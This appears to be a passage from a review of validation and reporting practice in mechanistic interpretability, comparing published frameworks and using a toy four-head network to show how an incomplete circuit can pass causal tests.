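Uncertainty is harder to estimate in a trained network. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several random seeds, reasonable changes to the settings and paraphrased inputs. They measure sensitivity to the settings as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the average. If three settings give sufficiencies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the sensitivity is 20/70, or about 0.29. One method's five-point lead over another means little if a change in settings moves each score by twenty points.

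Some of these additions need little computation. *The Dead Salmons* points out that researchers can estimate sampling error by resampling saved activations. Some null tests, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at one layer, take at most one run of the network. Searching for rival explanations and measuring completeness take much more computation, so researchers with limited computing resources should state how many alternatives and subsets they tried.

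The report should list tests that weren't run, because readers may otherwise assume that the explanation passed them. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2*, for instance, researchers who haven't tested sufficiency should mark it as an open question. The report should also include runs that crashed, ran out of memory or stopped at a time limit. Leaving these out would make a method that works on half the tasks look as good as one that works on all of them.

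### Where published guidance differs

There is broad agreement that researchers should state what they are explaining, use baselines and report unfavourable results. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers first specify the behaviour, the queries and the kinds of explanation they allow, then report the remaining error, any equally good explanations, the uncertainty and the results of null tests. Finally, they should state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain. These commitments are meant literally, but the paper's mathematical notation is optional.

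Barez and colleagues divide evaluation into five dimensions: the accuracy of attribution scores, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They suggest metrics for each dimension, and ask researchers to report all five and to compare sets with random sets of the same size.

The frameworks differ most on {A, C}. Barez and colleagues measure completeness partly by behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which removing the named parts has a meaningful effect. {A, C} scores 100%, so this measure doesn't reveal that B is missing. Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* lists 27 conditions, none of which involves comparing the set with the network after the same removals. One condition, minimality, requires that removing any member lowers performance. {A, C} fails it, but so does the correct set, {A, B, C}. The approach in *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes the two sets,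 provided the researcher includes interventions on single heads among the queries.

Thresholds also differ. Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* (2026) requires a necessity above 0.10, with random sets of the same size below 0.05, and a sufficiency of at least 0.70 on inputs not used to find the circuit. Fixing these numbers in advance stops researchers from changing them after seeing the results. But the numbers have no deeper justification, and the framework applies its 0.70 threshold to two different formulas. *Internal Validity* uses the simple ratio of the circuit's score to the network's, while *Criterion I2* uses normalised recovery, so a circuit that scores 75% by the first formula and 50% by the second passes only the first test.

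One of the framework's reference values also looks wrong. The framework gives the name movers in GPT-2 small a necessity of about 0.87, but Wang and colleagues found that ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Anyone who uses the framework should check such values against the original experiments.

*Internal Validity* gives more useful advice on specificity. A part that many computations pass through is necessary for all of them without carrying out any particular one. To detect this, researchers should also measure the part's effect on a related task. For the names circuit, the paper recommends subject-verb agreement and considers modular arithmetic too different to be informative. It adds that no published circuit study has reported a specificity ratio for a related task.

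### Choosing between explanations that pass

*Evaluating Explanations* addresses a later stage, when several explanations fit the evidence. Its Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties that philosophers of science regard as signs of a true theory. They include accuracy on the data used to build the explanation, fruitfulness (accuracy on new data), simplicity, and unification, which is the ability to explain several observations together. A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves

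log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data. If the data consist only of the intact run, {C} and {A, B, C} both have an accuracy of 1, and {C} is preferred because it is simpler. If the data include all 16 combinations, {C} rules out two results that occur, so its accuracy is 0 and its simplicity can't make up for that. The virtues therefore can't replace a wide range of tests, because a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong explanation if the tests are too narrow.

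Researchers also have to say which kind of simplicity they mean. The framework distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The same explanations can rank differently on these three measures.

The framework rates methods rather than individual results. According to the framework, circuit studies do well on causal claims but rarely explain several behaviours with the same parts or appeal to general principles. It rates compact proofs highly because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly. These ratings are judgements, so they are more useful for planning research than for scoring a comparison.

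### Assumptions and audits

{A, C} passed two causal tests but was still incomplete, because passing those tests identifies the mechanism only if no other parts are relevant. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise the general problem as "Validation is not identification." They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain what justifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and describe how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. A report on {A, C} that followed this advice would have to list the assumption that the two heads account for every route to "are", and testing that assumption would have revealed B.

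Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more partly did so. The sample is small, and Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves. Their larger audit of 30 papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would be unlikely to mention such a section. The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, and following it adds only a few paragraphs to a paper.

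Unstated choices can also make two careful studies impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because of their methods.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and turn what they learn into guidelines. They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study's inputs, baselines and replications hold up, but it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with the alternative label, several supposedly important parts of the model have no effect or the opposite effect, and the central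 claim fails. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist doesn't prove that a study is sound. A checklist can still catch an error like this if the report states the metric and includes the data needed to recalculate the result.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Hu and colleagues distinguish the inferences needed to get from a measurement to a mechanism, each of which requires its own evidence. These inferences concern whether information is present, whether the system uses it, what operation a part performs with it, how the parts depend on each other, and whether the same organisation appears under other conditions. The table applies these distinctions to the methods of all four traditions.

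| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or tuning curve links a part's activity to a property | The activity contains information about the property | Whether the system uses it |
| An attribution method gives a feature a high score | The feature has the kind of effect that the method's formula measures | The effects of other changes |
| A static slice leaves a part out | The part can't affect the chosen value | Whether the parts in the slice matter on a given input |
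| Ablating a part changes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the part under these conditions | What the part does |
| Ablating a part changes nothing | The other parts are enough under these conditions | Whether the part normally contributes |
| A set of parts preserves the behaviour alone | The set is one possible route | Whether the intact system relies on it |
| Interventions change exactly what a proposed operation predicts | The part probably performs that operation | How the parts fit together |
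| Combined interventions rule out other arrangements | The parts depend on each other in a particular way | Whether this holds elsewhere |
| The result recurs with other inputs, seeds and models | The result generalises across the conditions tested | Untested conditions |

Mechanistic Validity suggests wording for some of these cases. It would describe a sufficient but unnecessary set as "A capable route, not shown necessary", which fits both {C} and {A, B}. For a circuit tested with only one kind of ablation, it recommends naming the method in the claim and adding that nobody has tried alternatives.

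A complete list of parts does not specify a mechanism. A second network that writes "are" when any two of the three heads are on would have the same set, {A, B, C}, and single lesions would have no effect on it either. An engineer who wants to prevent "are" needs to know which rule the network follows, because removing A and B would work in the second network but not in the first, where C is enough. Testing pairs of heads distinguishes the two rules, just as silencing both sides of the motor cortex showed how the two halves of a mouse's brain support each other.

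*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) objects that many studies treat locating the relevant parts as a complete explanation. It cites work on language models that located stored facts in certain MLP layers, but intervening there didn't edit the facts as expected. One possible reason is that researchers misjudged what those layers do because nobody had spelled out the steps by which the model produced its answer.

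Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to reconsider their choice of parts as evidence comes in. Circuit studies have found that an algorithm can stay much the same during training and across model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds may learn different features that still cover much the same set of directions. A claim about the algorithm may therefore remain true when a claim about head 7 in layer 9 does not, so researchers should state which of the two they are making.

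Tests of all 16 on/off combinations show that, with ablated heads set to 0, the four-head network continues this sentence with "are" if C is on or if A and B are both on, and that D has no effect. If the researcher had run only the pruning search, they could have concluded at most that the set it returned is one sufficient route.
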